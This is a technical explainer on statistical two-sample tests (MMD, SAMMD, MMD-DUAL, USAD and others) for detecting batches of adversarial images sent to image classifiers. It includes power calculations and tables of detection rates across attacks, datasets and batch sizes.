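Carlini and Wagner repeated the test with their own attack, using the same approximation of the MMD as Grosse and colleagues and setting the threshold by permutation. They first checked the test on two random samples of clean test images, and it correctly failed to reject. It also failed to reject when one sample consisted of 100 adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, it failed to reject even with 10,000 adversarial examples, the size of the entire test set. Both experiments assumed a zero-knowledge attacker, one unaware of the detector.

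Grosse and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that optimization-based attacks defeat their approach, but add that these attacks take more computation. Carlini and Wagner conclude more broadly that statistical tests will not detect adversarial examples "without significant modification", reasoning that MMD is among the most powerful tests for high-dimensional data.

Their evidence is thinner than that conclusion suggests. They report the outcome only as p > 0.05, with no detection rate over repeated batches. A single miss with 100 images is compatible with a power of 50%, which would make the test fairly useful. Grosse and colleagues asked whether the test rejects every time, which is a different question, and the two sets of results are not directly comparable. (Their description of the permutation test also contains a slip. They write that a shuffle with a larger MMD than the observed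 one rejects the null hypothesis, when it counts in favour of it. The p-value they define, the share of such shuffles, is nevertheless the usual one.)

Carlini and Wagner do not say which clean CIFAR-10 images they compared with the 10,000 altered ones. If they used the originals of the same images, every altered image had a near-copy in the other sample and none in its own, which would make the two samples look more alike than independent samples would. Shuffling puts about half of these pairs in the same group, so the observed MMD² would be lower than the shuffled values by up to about 2/m, or 0.0002 for m = 10,000, and the test could miss a real difference of that size. Grosse and colleagues avoided this problem by drawing at random from 60,000 training images, so that an image and its altered version rarely appeared together.

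The failure on CIFAR-10 doesn't depend on this detail. Gao and colleagues repeated the experiment with images altered by six attacks, including FGSM, PGD, AutoAttack and the Carlini-Wagner attack, with perturbation budgets from 6/255 to 20/255. They tested sets of 500 images, evaluated each test on 100 random subsets, and repeated this 20 times. With a few hundred images drawn at random from thousands, few altered images would be compared with a set containing their originals. The Gaussian kernel with a fixed bandwidth still failed to detect the attacks.

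### Why the results differ

Part of the answer is the size of the change, which puts a limit on the MMD. Let x be a clean image and x′ its altered version, at a distance d. The squared distance between the corresponding points φ(x) and φ(x′) is 2 − 2k(x, x′), which for a Gaussian kernel with bandwidth ν is at most 2d²/ν². The distance between two averages cannot exceed the average distance between the paired points. If the attack works on every clean image, then

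MMD²(P, A) ≤ 2d̄²/ν²,

where d̄ is the average distance between an image and its altered version. Halving the size of the change reduces this limit to a quarter.

On MNIST, FGSM with ε = 0.275 moves an image by an L2 distance of at most 0.275 × √784 = 7.7. JSMA moves it by at most 4 if it alters 16 pixels, and the decision-tree attack by at most 1. In their other experiments on an unprotected MNIST network, Carlini and Wagner report an average of 2.05 for their attack. If their attack changed the images in the MMD experiment by a similar amount, the results fit the expected pattern, in which larger changes are easier to detect. The test caught changes of up to 7.7 with 50 images and up to 4 with 100. It missed changes of about 2 with 100 images, and it also missed the decision-tree attack's one-pixel changes.

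On CIFAR-10, the Carlini-Wagner attack changed images by an average distance of only 0.169, which is less than one brightness step per colour value when spread evenly. If two unrelated images are about 17 apart and ν² is half the median squared distance, as in the earlier bandwidth example, the limit on MMD² is about 0.0004. The true value could be much smaller, since changes in different directions partly cancel when averaged.

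The size of the changes cannot be the whole explanation, though. Gao and colleagues' FGSM images changed by up to 1.3 at the smallest budget and 4.3 at the largest, roughly 8 to 26 times as much as the Carlini-Wagner images on CIFAR-10. The test with the fixed kernel failed to detect these changes with 500 images, yet 100 images were enough to detect JSMA changes of at most 4 on MNIST.

The black border around MNIST digits may explain some of this. The makers of MNIST centred each digit on a larger black grid, so the pixels around the edge are almost always exactly zero, and attacks tend to leave them slightly above zero. Carlini and Wagner discovered the effect while examining a detector by Hendrycks and Gimpel that uses principal component analysis (PCA), a method that re-describes images in terms of the directions in which they vary most. On MNIST, adversarial examples had unusually large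 values in the last components, the directions in which clean images hardly vary. The last 74 of the 784 components account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance in the training images, so even a faint grey in the border produces unusually large values there. On CIFAR-10, which has no such border, the same analysis showed no detectable difference.

That finding concerns a PCA detector, and none of these papers shows that it explains the MMD results, though it plausibly contributes. If pixel values must stay within the valid range, a black pixel can only get brighter, so changes to a black background all go in the same direction and add up across images. Suppose that FGSM with ε = 0.275 brightens half of the pixels in a two-pixel frame around each digit, with a different half in each image. The average of each of the 208 pixels in the frame rises by about 0.14, which alone moves the mean image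 by a Euclidean distance of about 2. In a photograph, most pixels can get brighter or darker, so more of the changes cancel. But changes to the border aren't enough for MMD to detect an attack, because the Carlini-Wagner attack also leaves grey there and the test missed it. A Gaussian kernel on raw pixels gives every pixel equal weight, so a faint trace in the border has very little effect compared with the differences between digits.

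The third part of the explanation, which Gao and colleagues emphasize, is the kernel itself. They argue that a Gaussian kernel needs many more observations because it treats all regions of the data alike instead of concentrating on those where the two distributions differ. They also fault the earlier studies for not choosing the bandwidth to maximize power. Their comparison on CIFAR-10 supports the second point. Against FGSM and against Square, an attack that needs only the classifier's output scores, a Gaussian kernel on the same raw pixels did much better once they had optimized its bandwidth. The pixels of the altered images therefore do contain evidence of the attack, which the test missed with a fixed bandwidth.

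## Testing a classifier's internal features with a trained kernel

Optimizing the bandwidth of a Gaussian kernel helped the test detect attacks, but the kernel still compared images pixel by pixel. Semantic-aware MMD (SAMMD), a test by Gao and colleagues, instead compares what they call semantic features, the activations of a late layer of the classifier. It also tunes the kernel to maximize the test's power.

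### Why late layers show an attack more clearly

An attacker limited to small pixel changes can barely change an image's distance to other images in pixel space, but a successful attack must change the activations near the classifier's output. In ResNet-18, a common 18-layer network, the last hidden layer turns each image into 512 numbers. The output layer scores each class with a weighted sum of those numbers, and the class with the highest score becomes the label, so the attacker cannot change the label without changing the 512 numbers.

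Suppose a photograph of a cat scores 8 points higher as "cat" than as "dog", and the weight vectors for the two classes are 2 apart. An attack must then move the features by at least 8/2 = 4 to change the label to "dog". If the features of unrelated images are typically 10 apart, a Gaussian kernel with ν² equal to half the median squared distance gives an image altered by this minimum amount a similarity of 0.73 to its original. The similarity was 0.98 in the earlier pixel example, which used the same bandwidth rule.

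This argument shows that the features of each altered image must move, but not that the batch as a whole must look unusual. If the altered cats landed exactly where real dogs lie, and the altered dogs where real cats lie, the features of a mixed batch could have the same distribution as before.

Gao and colleagues found otherwise. They plotted the features of CIFAR-10 images with t-SNE, a method for drawing high-dimensional data in two dimensions. Clean images formed clear groups by class, while adversarial images lost this structure. They also computed the MMD between clean and adversarial images at five layers of ResNet-18. The last convolutional stage separated them better than the three earlier ones. They chose the layer after it, which averages each channel of that stage into a single number, because it has fewer dimensions and still shows a large difference.

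A weakness of the comparison between layers is that the size of an MMD depends on how well the kernel's bandwidth suits the distances at each layer. The detection rates are better evidence. In a further experiment, SAMMD detected attacks more often than tests that used raw pixels or features learned for the purpose, even when all the tests used the same method to set their thresholds.

### The kernel, term by term

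SAMMD takes the form of its kernel from Liu, Xu and colleagues' *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests* (2020). They wanted a kernel that, unlike a Gaussian one, could treat different regions of the data differently. In one of their examples, both distributions have nine clusters of points in a plane, with the same centres, but the clusters are round in P and each has its own shape in Q. No single bandwidth suits all nine. A deep kernel first passes the inputs through a neural network, which can stretch each region in the direction that matters there.

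The kernel is

k(x, y) = [(1 − ε₀) · s(x, y) + ε₀] · q(x, y).

- s(x, y) is a Gaussian kernel on the features of the two images. It is close to 1 when the network represents them similarly.
- q(x, y) is a Gaussian kernel on the images themselves, with its own bandwidth.
- ε₀ is a number between 0 and 1 that limits how far the features can lower the similarity. It has nothing to do with the perturbation budget ε.

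In this example, two images have pixel similarity q = 0.6, and ε₀ is set to 0.1. If their features are similar, with s = 0.9, then k = (0.81 + 0.1) × 0.6 ≈ 0.55. If their features are far apart, with s = 0.05, then k = (0.045 + 0.1) × 0.6 ≈ 0.09. The difference in k comes entirely from the features, since q is the same in both cases.

The other two terms let the test detect differences that the features miss. A network can give different images identical features, so a kernel that used only the features would miss any difference between distributions that the network ignores. Multiplying out the formula gives (1 − ε₀)sq + ε₀q, and the squared MMD splits in the same way. It is therefore at least ε₀ times the squared MMD of the pixel kernel q, which is zero only when P = Q. So the test remains consistent even if the features are useless. According to Liu and colleagues, q also helps during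 training by preventing the kernel from treating very distant inputs as similar.

Liu and colleagues train a new network to produce features for each comparison, and their deep kernels can have hundreds of thousands of parameters. SAMMD takes its features from the classifier as it is and trains only three parameters: the two bandwidths and ε₀.

### What the training maximizes

A kernel with a larger MMD isn't necessarily better, because the MMD also depends on the kernel's scale. What matters is how far the squared MMD stands out from its own random variation. For this reason, both groups maximize

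J = MMD²/σ,

where σ measures how much the estimate varies from one pair of samples to another. Liu and colleagues credit the criterion to *Generative Models and Model Criticism via Optimized Maximum Mean Discrepancy* (2016).

The criterion comes from an approximate formula for the power of the test. Suppose that the reference set and the query batch both contain n images. When P ≠ Q and n is large, the estimate of MMD² is roughly normally distributed around the true value with standard deviation σ/√n. When P = Q, the estimate varies much less, on the order of 1/n, so the threshold for n times the estimate settles at a constant, r. The test flags the batch when the estimate exceeds r/n, and the probability of this is

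power ≈ Φ(√n · MMD²/σ − r/(√n · σ)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

Let MMD² = 0.01, σ = 0.1 and r = 1. With n = 100, both terms inside the brackets equal 1, so the power is Φ(0) = 0.50. With n = 400, the first term rises to 2 and the second falls to 0.5, so the power rises to Φ(1.5) = 0.93. A kernel that doubled MMD² without changing σ or r would raise the power at n = 100 to Φ(1) = 0.84.

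| Images in each sample | Power with MMD² = 0.01 | Power with MMD² = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 200 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| 400 | 0.93 | 1.00 |

As n grows, the second term shrinks and the first dominates, so maximizing J approximately maximizes the power. In small samples the second term matters too. Another kernel with the same J but half the ratio r/σ would have a power of 0.69 instead of 0.50 at n = 100, but the criterion would rate the two kernels equally.

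The formula also fails for very small samples. At n = 10 it gives a power of 0.2% in this example, far below the 5% false-positive rate that α = 0.05 allows. It is useful for comparing kernels on batches of hundreds of images, but not for predicting the detection rate on ten.

Gao and colleagues adapt the formula to adversarial images that depend on one another, as when an attacker makes several from the same photograph. In their version, σ is multiplied by a constant C₁. If C₁ were 2 in the example, the power at n = 400 would fall from 0.93 to 0.77. Because C₁ has an upper bound, they leave it out of the training criterion.

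The defender has to estimate J, since the true distributions are unknown. MMD² comes from the usual unbiased estimate. For σ, Liu and colleagues pair up the samples and compute, for every two pairs,

H_ij = k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − k(xᵢ, yⱼ) − k(yᵢ, xⱼ).

Averaging H_ij over j gives one number for each pair i, and the estimate of σ² is four times the variance of those numbers. The algorithm adds 10⁻⁸ to this estimate to keep the ratio from becoming extremely large when the variance is close to zero. Training then adjusts the kernel's parameters by gradient steps that increase the estimated J.

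Liu and colleagues tested how much the training criterion matters by comparing real MNIST digits with digits from a generative network. With 400 images of each kind, a deep kernel trained to maximize J detected the difference 99.6% of the time. The rate was 76.0% when they trained the same kernel to maximize the MMD alone, and 80.3% when they trained its features as part of an ordinary classifier. It was 36.3% for a Gaussian kernel on raw pixels whose bandwidth was chosen to maximize J. None of these images were adversarial, but the task is similar because the two sets look alike and differ in ways that a simple pixel kernel largely misses.

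### Why not train a classifier to tell the samples apart?

A defender could train a second classifier, instead of a kernel, to distinguish reference images from queries. If P = Q, its accuracy on new images should be about 50%, and a clearly higher accuracy is evidence that P and Q differ. Liu and colleagues show that this is a special case of the MMD test. Suppose f(x) is the classifier's score, with positive values meaning "reference", and the kernel equals 1/4 when two images both have positive scores and 0 otherwise. The MMD with this kernel equals the absolute difference between the classifier's accuracy and one half.

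The classifier test discards information because it counts an image that the classifier confidently places among the queries the same as one it barely places there. The classifier is also fixed after training, whereas a deep kernel test fixes only the features and uses the test data to determine how the two samples differ in them. In the MNIST experiment, the accuracy test detected the generated digits 64.6% of the time, compared with 99.6% for the deep kernel.

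Greater power also makes a test more sensitive to differences that no attacker caused. Liu and colleagues compared the CIFAR-10 test images with CIFAR-10.1, which other researchers later assembled as a new sample of the same kind of photograph. The test rejected the null hypothesis in 74.4% of trials with the deep kernel and 31.6% with the optimized Gaussian kernel. Classifiers do score lower on CIFAR-10.1, so this finding is useful to someone monitoring accuracy, but it would be a false lead for someone looking for attacks.

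### The cost of training in data

As with a bandwidth chosen to maximize the observed difference, the defender has to train the kernel on separate data or retrain it after every shuffle, which would take hundreds of training runs.

Both groups split the data instead. They train the kernel on one part of each sample, fix it, and run the test on the rest. If the query batch is clean, the kernel may still latch onto accidental differences in the training part, but these have no reason to recur in the part that it tests. (Both published algorithms compute the p-value as b/R, without adding one to b and R, so anyone implementing them should make that correction.)

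The split uses up queries as well as reference images. With 100 queries, an even split leaves only 50 for the test. In the worked example, this cuts the power from 0.50 to 0.24, so training the kernel raises power overall only if it more than doubles MMD².

Splitting the data evenly between training and testing isn't necessarily best. Liu and colleagues derive a bound on the test's power for large samples and show that, with perfect optimization, the ideal number of training points grows slightly faster than N^(3/4), where N is the total number of points. Ignoring the logarithmic factor, 16 times as much data requires 8 times as many training points, so the share needed for training falls as the sample grows. The result doesn't give the constant, so a defender can't use it to decide how to divide 100 queries.

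Gao and colleagues trained each SAMMD kernel on 500 clean and 500 adversarial images, then tested it on other images from the same sets. To repeat the procedure on live traffic with batches of 500, a provider would need about 1,000 queries from the suspect source. It could need fewer queries by training the kernel in advance on its own attacks, but the test would then work best against similar attacks.

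Computing time is a smaller concern. Gao and colleagues report an average runtime of 12.5 seconds for SAMMD on a single graphics card, compared with 47.3 seconds for a deep kernel that learns its own features and 1.2 seconds for a fixed Gaussian kernel.

### How well SAMMD detected attacks

Gao and colleagues tested SAMMD with ResNet-18 and the deeper ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, which contains house numbers cropped from street photographs. On these two datasets, they used the same six attacks and budgets as in their experiment with the fixed Gaussian kernel. One of the six is the basic iterative method (BIM), which repeats the FGSM step without PGD's random start. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has a wider range of objects, they used a larger network, a Wide ResNet, and ran only PGD and AutoAttack.

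They set α to 0.05 and used only adversarial images whose originals the classifier had labelled correctly.

SAMMD had the highest power across the attacks and budgets. The other tests used fixed and optimized Gaussian kernels, the deep kernel of Liu and colleagues, or trained classifiers, and two compared the samples at chosen points or frequencies. Attacks on SVHN were easier to detect than attacks on CIFAR-10. When both samples were clean, SAMMD raised a false alarm 5.3% of the time on SVHN and 4.9% on Tiny-ImageNet, close to the intended 5%. It sets its threshold with the wild bootstrap, a resampling method for data whose items may depend on one another, instead of an ordinary permutation test.

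The comparison with the deep kernel is the most informative, because the two tests use the same formula with different features. The deep kernel's network has to learn its features from 500 images of each kind. SAMMD takes its features from a classifier already trained on 50,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images, and the attacker had to disturb those same features. That is probably why SAMMD did better than the deep kernel, even though it trains only three parameters rather than a whole network.

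These results apply to attackers who do not try to evade the detector. The smallest perturbation budget was 6/255, or six brightness steps per pixel, so the results do not show how the test performs when changes are limited to one or two steps.

### Features from a network that nobody attacked

A defender may not know which classifier the attacker targeted. A team that buys training data, for example, may receive images that someone altered to fool a competitor's model. Gao and colleagues simulated this by training ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 on the same clean images. They made adversarial examples with PGD at ε = 8/255 against one network and took the semantic features from the other. SAMMD still worked well with batches of 10 to 100 images and with batches that mixed clean and adversarial images.

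They attribute this to transferability, the tendency of adversarial examples made for one network to fool others. An image that also fools the defender's network must move that network's features across a decision boundary. If the attack doesn't transfer, the features need not cross one and may barely move.

ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 have similar architectures, so attacks should transfer between them more easily than between very different networks. In a harder test, Zhou and colleagues made adversarial examples against several networks, including a Swin Transformer, whose architecture is quite different, and tried to detect them using features from ResNet-18. They report that detection remained strong, but they used their own statistics, which, unlike MMD, do not compare the average position of the features. The result therefore supports using features from another network more than it supports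 using SAMMD.

### Features that made the test invalid

Gao and colleagues also built two MMD tests on features that other researchers had designed for detecting single adversarial inputs. One used local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), which estimates how many dimensions the data have around an image from the distances to its nearest neighbours. The other used the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's activations lie from the average for a class, allowing for the directions in which that class normally varies. Both tests flagged clean batches far more often than 5% of the time, which would make a high detection rate hard to interpret, since a test that flags everything also detects every attack. Gao and colleagues therefore rejected both tests as invalid and didn't measure their power in the later experiments.

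They explain the failure by the features' sensitivity to any perturbation, which makes the tests flag clean images as adversarial. This can't be the full explanation if the thresholds came from a permutation test. If the defender computes every image's features by the same fixed rule, two clean samples have features from the same distribution. Greater sensitivity would then raise the shuffled statistics as much as the observed one, so the false-alarm rate would stay at 5%.

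The two clean samples must therefore have been treated differently, or the method for setting the threshold must have been inaccurate for these features. LID could cause a difference in treatment because an image's value depends on which other images serve as its neighbours. If the defender searches for neighbours separately in the reference set and the query batch, the values no longer come from one fixed rule. The Mahalanobis distance has a similar weakness if the reference set includes images used to calculate the class averages, since those images tend to lie closer to the averages than new ones do.

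The same caution applies to SAMMD, because a classifier usually fits its training images more closely than new images, and the features of the two sets can differ even when both are clean. The reference set should therefore contain only images the classifier did not train on. Before using any set of features, a defender should run the test on many pairs of clean samples and check that it flags about 5% of the pairs.

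### Access to the model, and SAMMD's position since 2021

SAMMD and the detector of Zhou and colleagues both require access to a classifier's internal activations. Zhou and colleagues leave the case of a defender who sees only labels or confidence scores to future work. The defender needs full access to a network trained on similar images, but the experiments with a second network suggest that it need not be the one under attack.

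SAMMD was the strongest of the tests that Gao and colleagues compared when they presented it in 2021, and later researchers have used it as a benchmark. Newer tests outperform it on small batches. Zhou and colleagues found that, with ten PGD images at ε = 4/255, SAMMD detected the attack 29% of the time, while a test that compares the spread of the same kind of features detected it every time.

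## Detecting small batches and batches with few adversarial inputs

A provider that wants to stop an attack early has to decide after a few dozen queries, and many of those may be clean. Both conditions weaken the MMD test. Zhou and colleagues measured the effect of batch size on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, using query batches made up entirely of adversarial images generated by PGD with a budget of 4/255. The table gives the share of batches that each test flagged at α = 0.05.

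| Test | 10 queries | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAMMD | 0.292 | 0.486 | 0.650 | 0.756 | 0.832 |
| MMDAgg | 0.342 | 0.476 | 0.632 | 0.816 | 0.912 |
| MMD-FUSE | 0.524 | 0.892 | 0.994 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| MMD-DUAL | 0.752 | 0.978 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| PCD | 0.486 | 0.828 | 0.958 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| VD | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| USAD | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

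SAMMD, which applies a trained kernel to the classifier's late-layer features, flags 83% of batches of 50 but only 29% of batches of ten. MMDAgg, MMD-FUSE and MMD-DUAL also use the MMD but combine several kernels, and the best of them flags 75% of batches of ten. Uncertainty-aware statistical adversarial detection (USAD) combines two new statistics, variance discrepancy (VD) and perturbation-based covariance discrepancy (PCD). VD alone flags every batch, so PCD does not improve USAD's detection rate in this experiment.

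The authors ran these comparisons themselves, and some of them also helped develop two of the rival tests, SAMMD and MMD-DUAL. They limited the three multi-kernel tests to two kernels each, to match the two statistics in USAD. MMD-FUSE normally uses ten bandwidths for each type of kernel, according to *The Representation Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2023). The authors also ran the iterative attacks for only five steps and kept only the images that fooled the classifier.

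Their results for the same test also vary between experiments. For 50 queries with the same attack, budget and network, they report a detection rate of 83% for SAMMD in one table and 56% in another. Small differences between tests are therefore unreliable, but variation of this size would not explain a gap between 29% and 100%.

### Combining several kernels

Setting data aside to train a kernel is a bigger problem when the batch is small. *Meta Two-Sample Testing* (2021) states that with too few training inputs, the estimate of the power criterion is poor and the kernel overfits. The defender can instead run the test with several kernels at once, which avoids having to choose a single bandwidth. *Two-Sample Testing via Generative Processes* (2026) lists this as one way to adapt a test to the data without splitting them.

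MMDAgg, from *MMD Aggregated Two-Sample Test* (Schrab, Kim and colleagues, 2023), runs a separate MMD test for each kernel. It flags the batch if any of these tests rejects at a specially chosen cut-off (*Boosting the Power of Kernel Two-Sample Tests*, 2023). The cut-offs must be stricter than α, because ten independent tests at α = 5% would flag 40% of clean batches. Schrab and colleagues report that MMDAgg closely matches the power of tests that use neural networks on real images.

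Biggs, Schrab and Gretton (2023) developed MMD-FUSE, which merges the MMD values into one statistic before testing:

FUSE = (1/λ) · log(average over kernels of exp(λ · MMD²ₖ / Nₖ)).

Here MMD²ₖ is the estimate with kernel k, and Nₖ is the root mean square of that kernel's values over all pairs in the pooled sample. Dividing by Nₖ puts the kernels on a common scale. The number λ controls how strongly the largest value dominates. With λ = 10 and scaled values of 0.1 and 0.5 from two kernels, the statistic is 0.43, between their average (0.30) and their maximum (0.50).

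*Classical and quantum kernel fusion for two-sample testing* (2025) explains that the formula avoids taking the maximum because the maximum would rise with every kernel added, relevant or not. In a permutation test the shuffled values would rise too, so the main harm would be a loss of power. Biggs and colleagues also let the defender choose the kernels from the pooled data, as long as the choice doesn't depend on how the pool is divided. The defender therefore doesn't have to hold back queries for training.

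MMD-DUAL splits the data and trains several kernels together. Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2025) presented it in *DUAL* after finding that extra kernels can reduce power. On BLOB, a synthetic dataset, some random sets of five kernels detected the difference more often than the full set of 20. They also found that adding a somewhat weaker kernel to a strong one helped more when it captured different information than adding a stronger kernel that captured mostly the same information. Adding a very weak kernel lowered power, no matter how different its information was.

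The MMD-DUAL statistic therefore allows for the correlation between kernels:

T = n² · uᵀC⁻¹u,

where u lists the MMD² estimates and C is the covariance matrix of n times those estimates on clean data. Suppose that two estimates are both two standard deviations above zero. If they are uncorrelated, T = 2² + 2² = 8. If their correlation is 0.9, T is only 4.2, hardly more than the 4 that either estimate would give alone. After training, the test uses only kernels that performed well individually on the training data.

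### The spread of the features

VD measures how widely the features of each sample are scattered. Let f(x) be the late-layer features of an image x, and let ℓ be a Gaussian kernel on those features. The spread of the clean distribution is

V(P) = E ℓ(f(x), f(x)) − E ℓ(f(x), f(x′)),

where x and x′ are independent draws from P. The first term is always 1 for a Gaussian kernel, so V(P) is one minus the average similarity between two clean images. V(Q) has the same form, and

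VD = (V(P) − V(Q))².

VD is the squared difference between the average similarity within one sample and the average similarity within the other. Unlike the MMD, it ignores similarities between the samples. Because the difference is squared, an attack that draws the features together counts as much as one that scatters them.

Zhou and colleagues expect attacks to change the spread by pushing images away from the region where clean images lie. They argue that the MMD misses this change because it compares only the mean embeddings. Their plot of individual batches supports this argument, since clean and adversarial batches differ clearly in spread but have overlapping MMD values.

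However, with a Gaussian kernel, the mean embedding determines the spread. The average similarity within P equals ‖μ_P‖², the squared length of the mean embedding, so V(P) = 1 − ‖μ_P‖². With enough data, an MMD test using the same kernel and features would therefore detect every difference that VD detects. VD has an advantage on small batches because its estimate can be much less noisy relative to the difference it measures.

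Suppose each image has 64 independent, normally distributed features with mean zero and a variance of 1 for clean images and 1.2 for adversarial ones. Let the kernel be exp(−d²/128), where d is the distance between two images and 128 is close to the median squared distance between clean images. The average kernel value is 0.3736 for two clean images, 0.3079 for two adversarial images and 0.3391 for one of each.

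The MMD² is then only 0.0033. With 50 images in each sample, that is 1.3 times the standard deviation of its estimate on clean data, which is about 0.0026. The difference in spread is 0.066, five times the standard deviation of its estimate, which is about 0.013.

VD is consistent only against attacks that change the spread of the features, though. If an attack moved the features of every image by the same amount in the same direction, the distances within the batch would stay the same, so VD would be zero however large the move was. The MMD would detect such an attack.

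Maximum variance discrepancy, an existing statistic, compares the full covariance structure in the kernel's space, whereas VD compares only the total variance. With 50 images in each sample, VD still had more power against all four attacks that Zhou and colleagues tried. It detected FGSM 96% of the time, compared with 52% for maximum variance discrepancy.

### The response to added noise

PCD measures how an image's features change when the image receives a little random noise. An attack with a small budget often moves an image only just across a decision boundary, so Zhou and colleagues expect the features of adversarial examples to be less stable than those of clean inputs. The statistic takes four steps to compute:

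1. Make K copies of an image x and add independent Gaussian noise δₖ to each. The experiments use K = 200 and a standard deviation of 1/255, or one brightness step.
2. Compute the features of every copy and their average, f̄ₓ.
3. Compute the covariance matrix of the features,
   Σₓ = [1/(K − 1)] Σₖ (f(x + δₖ) − f̄ₓ)(f(x + δₖ) − f̄ₓ)ᵀ.
4. Do the same for every image in both samples, and apply the unbiased MMD² formula to the covariance matrices instead of the images.

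The diagonal of Σₓ shows how much each feature varies under the noise, and the other entries show which features vary together. They compare the matrices with two kernels. The first is ρ(Σₓ, Σᵧ) = exp(−‖Σₓ − Σᵧ‖²/b²), where b is a bandwidth, and the second applies the same formula to the logarithms of the matrices. Before computing the matrices, they reduce the number of features with principal component analysis.

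An MMD test on features computes each image's features only once, so no amount of data would let it distinguish two images that have identical features but respond differently to noise. PCD therefore adds information that this test lacks, whereas VD uses the same information as the test more efficiently. PCD also compares whole distributions of matrices, so it can detect adversarial examples that are unusually stable, for example because a strong attack pushed them far past the decision boundary.

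In a synthetic experiment, Zhou and colleagues showed that VD responds to the spread of the queries and PCD to their distance from the decision boundary. They used a classifier with two inputs and a straight boundary. When they widened the spread from 0.05 to 0.40 without moving the queries closer to the boundary, VD rose from 0.004 to 0.218 and PCD stayed at zero. When they instead reduced the distance to the boundary from 0.50 to 0.02, PCD rose from zero to 1.64 and VD stayed near 0.003.

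The evidence from real attacks is weaker because it covers only a few attacks, which also differ in other ways. At a budget of 1/255 on CIFAR-10, VD more easily detected attacks that changed the spread more. It detected 26% of the batches for AutoAttack, which changed the spread by 0.046, and 79% for FGSM, which changed it by 0.140. FGSM's images also lay closest to the boundary, and PCD detected them most often.

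PCD is slower than VD because it runs the classifier 200 times per image. With 50 images in each sample, a test on CIFAR-10 took 0.016 seconds with VD, 0.024 with SAMMD and 0.132 with USAD. On ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, USAD took 0.772 seconds. The defender can reduce the running time by using fewer copies. In batches of ten, PCD's power was 0.50 with either 100 or 200 copies, but 0.35 with 50.

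### Weighting the two statistics

USAD combines VD and PCD in the same way that MMD-DUAL combines kernels. If t is the pair (VD, PCD), the statistic is

T = tᵀC⁻¹t,

where C is the covariance matrix of the pair on clean data. To estimate C, the defender repeatedly draws two separate groups of n and m images from a clean pool and computes both statistics for each draw. C then stays fixed while a permutation test sets the threshold for T. The proof that USAD controls its false-alarm rate assumes that C comes from images outside the tested samples, so the defender should set some clean images aside for this purpose.

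According to Zhou and colleagues, MMDAgg and MMD-FUSE are unsuitable for combining VD and PCD because they are designed for statistics of the same form. VD is a squared difference in spread, while PCD is an MMD between matrices. The inverse covariance matrix puts them on a common scale.

The weighting makes only a modest difference. With 50 PGD images and a budget of 1/255, USAD flagged 80% of batches, VD alone flagged 77%, and an equal-weight sum of VD and PCD flagged 75%. At 2/255, USAD and VD alone both flagged 78%. In a similar experiment, adding the MMD as a third statistic lowered the detection rate from 77% to 61% at 1/255 and from 78% to 70% at 2/255. A statistic that carries little signal still adds noise, so testing for more kinds of difference can make an existing difference harder to detect.

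PCD is more valuable when an attack barely changes the spread. On ImageNet-1K with ResNet-50 features, VD flagged 52% of batches attacked with FGSM at 4/255, while PCD flagged 93% and USAD 97%. With ViT-B-16, a vision transformer, VD flagged 64% of FGSM batches at 8/255 and PCD flagged all of them. PCD also makes USAD harder to evade than VD alone when the attacker knows the test.

### Changes of one brightness step

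The perfect detection rates at 4/255 do not hold at the smallest budget, ε = 1/255. The next table shows the power of SAMMD and USAD at this budget with 50 queries, all adversarial.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18: SAMMD | USAD | ImageNet-1K, ResNet-50: SAMMD | USAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 0.160 | 0.298 | 0.107 | 0.748 |
| BIM | 0.148 | 0.219 | 0.102 | 0.196 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.147 | 0.528 | 0.055 | 0.640 |
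| FGSM | 0.190 | 0.810 | 0.051 | 0.135 |
| PGD | 0.192 | 0.663 | 0.090 | 0.217 |

USAD misses about four in five BIM batches on both datasets. On ImageNet-1K it also misses most PGD and FGSM batches, and its 13.5% detection rate for FGSM is not far above the 5% false-alarm rate set by α. USAD still has more power than SAMMD in every row.

The ranking of attacks by detection rate also changes between datasets. USAD detects FGSM most often on CIFAR-10 but least often on ImageNet-1K. A defender therefore can't conclude from one dataset that a given attack is easy to detect.

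Detection also depends on the network that supplies the features. With features from ViT-B-16 on ImageNet-1K, USAD flagged every batch from all five attacks at 1/255, and SAMMD flagged between 47% and 76%.

Features from a network that the attacker did not target can work better than those from the target. When Zhou and colleagues attacked a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 with BIM at 4/255, USAD flagged 86% of the batches using that network's features and all of them using ResNet-18's. For SAMMD, switching to ResNet-18's features lowered the detection rate from 75% to 39% on AutoAttack but raised it from 50% to 77% on FGSM.

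With a perturbation budget of 2/255 and 50 queries, USAD detected PGD on CIFAR-10 92.5% of the time in the main experiments and 76% to 78% of the time in three supplementary ones. At 4/255, it detected at least 96% of the fully adversarial batches of 50 on all three networks in the main experiments. A team relying on detection at budgets as small as 2/255 should measure the power on its own network and data.

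### How dilution weakens the signal

In real traffic, adversarial queries are usually mixed with clean ones. If a fraction η of a batch is adversarial, MMD² falls to η² times its value for a fully adversarial batch.

The noise depends on the sizes of both samples. When all inputs are clean and the samples are not tiny, the variance of the unbiased MMD² estimate is roughly proportional to

2/n² + 2/m² + 4/(nm) = 2(1/n + 1/m)².

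The standard deviation, and with it the permutation threshold, is therefore proportional to 1/n + 1/m. The inverse of this sum is the effective sample size,

n_eff = nm/(n + m),

and the ratio of signal to noise is proportional to η² · n_eff. If the adversarial fraction halves, the defender needs about four times the effective sample size to compensate.

Zhou and colleagues derive the same scaling for VD and PCD. Informally, they show that a test misses the attack with probability at most β once η² · n_eff · Δ² exceeds a constant times log(1/α) + log(1/β), where Δ measures how much the clean and adversarial distributions differ in the tested property. The formula shows how the required sample grows, but it doesn't give a batch size because the constant is unknown.

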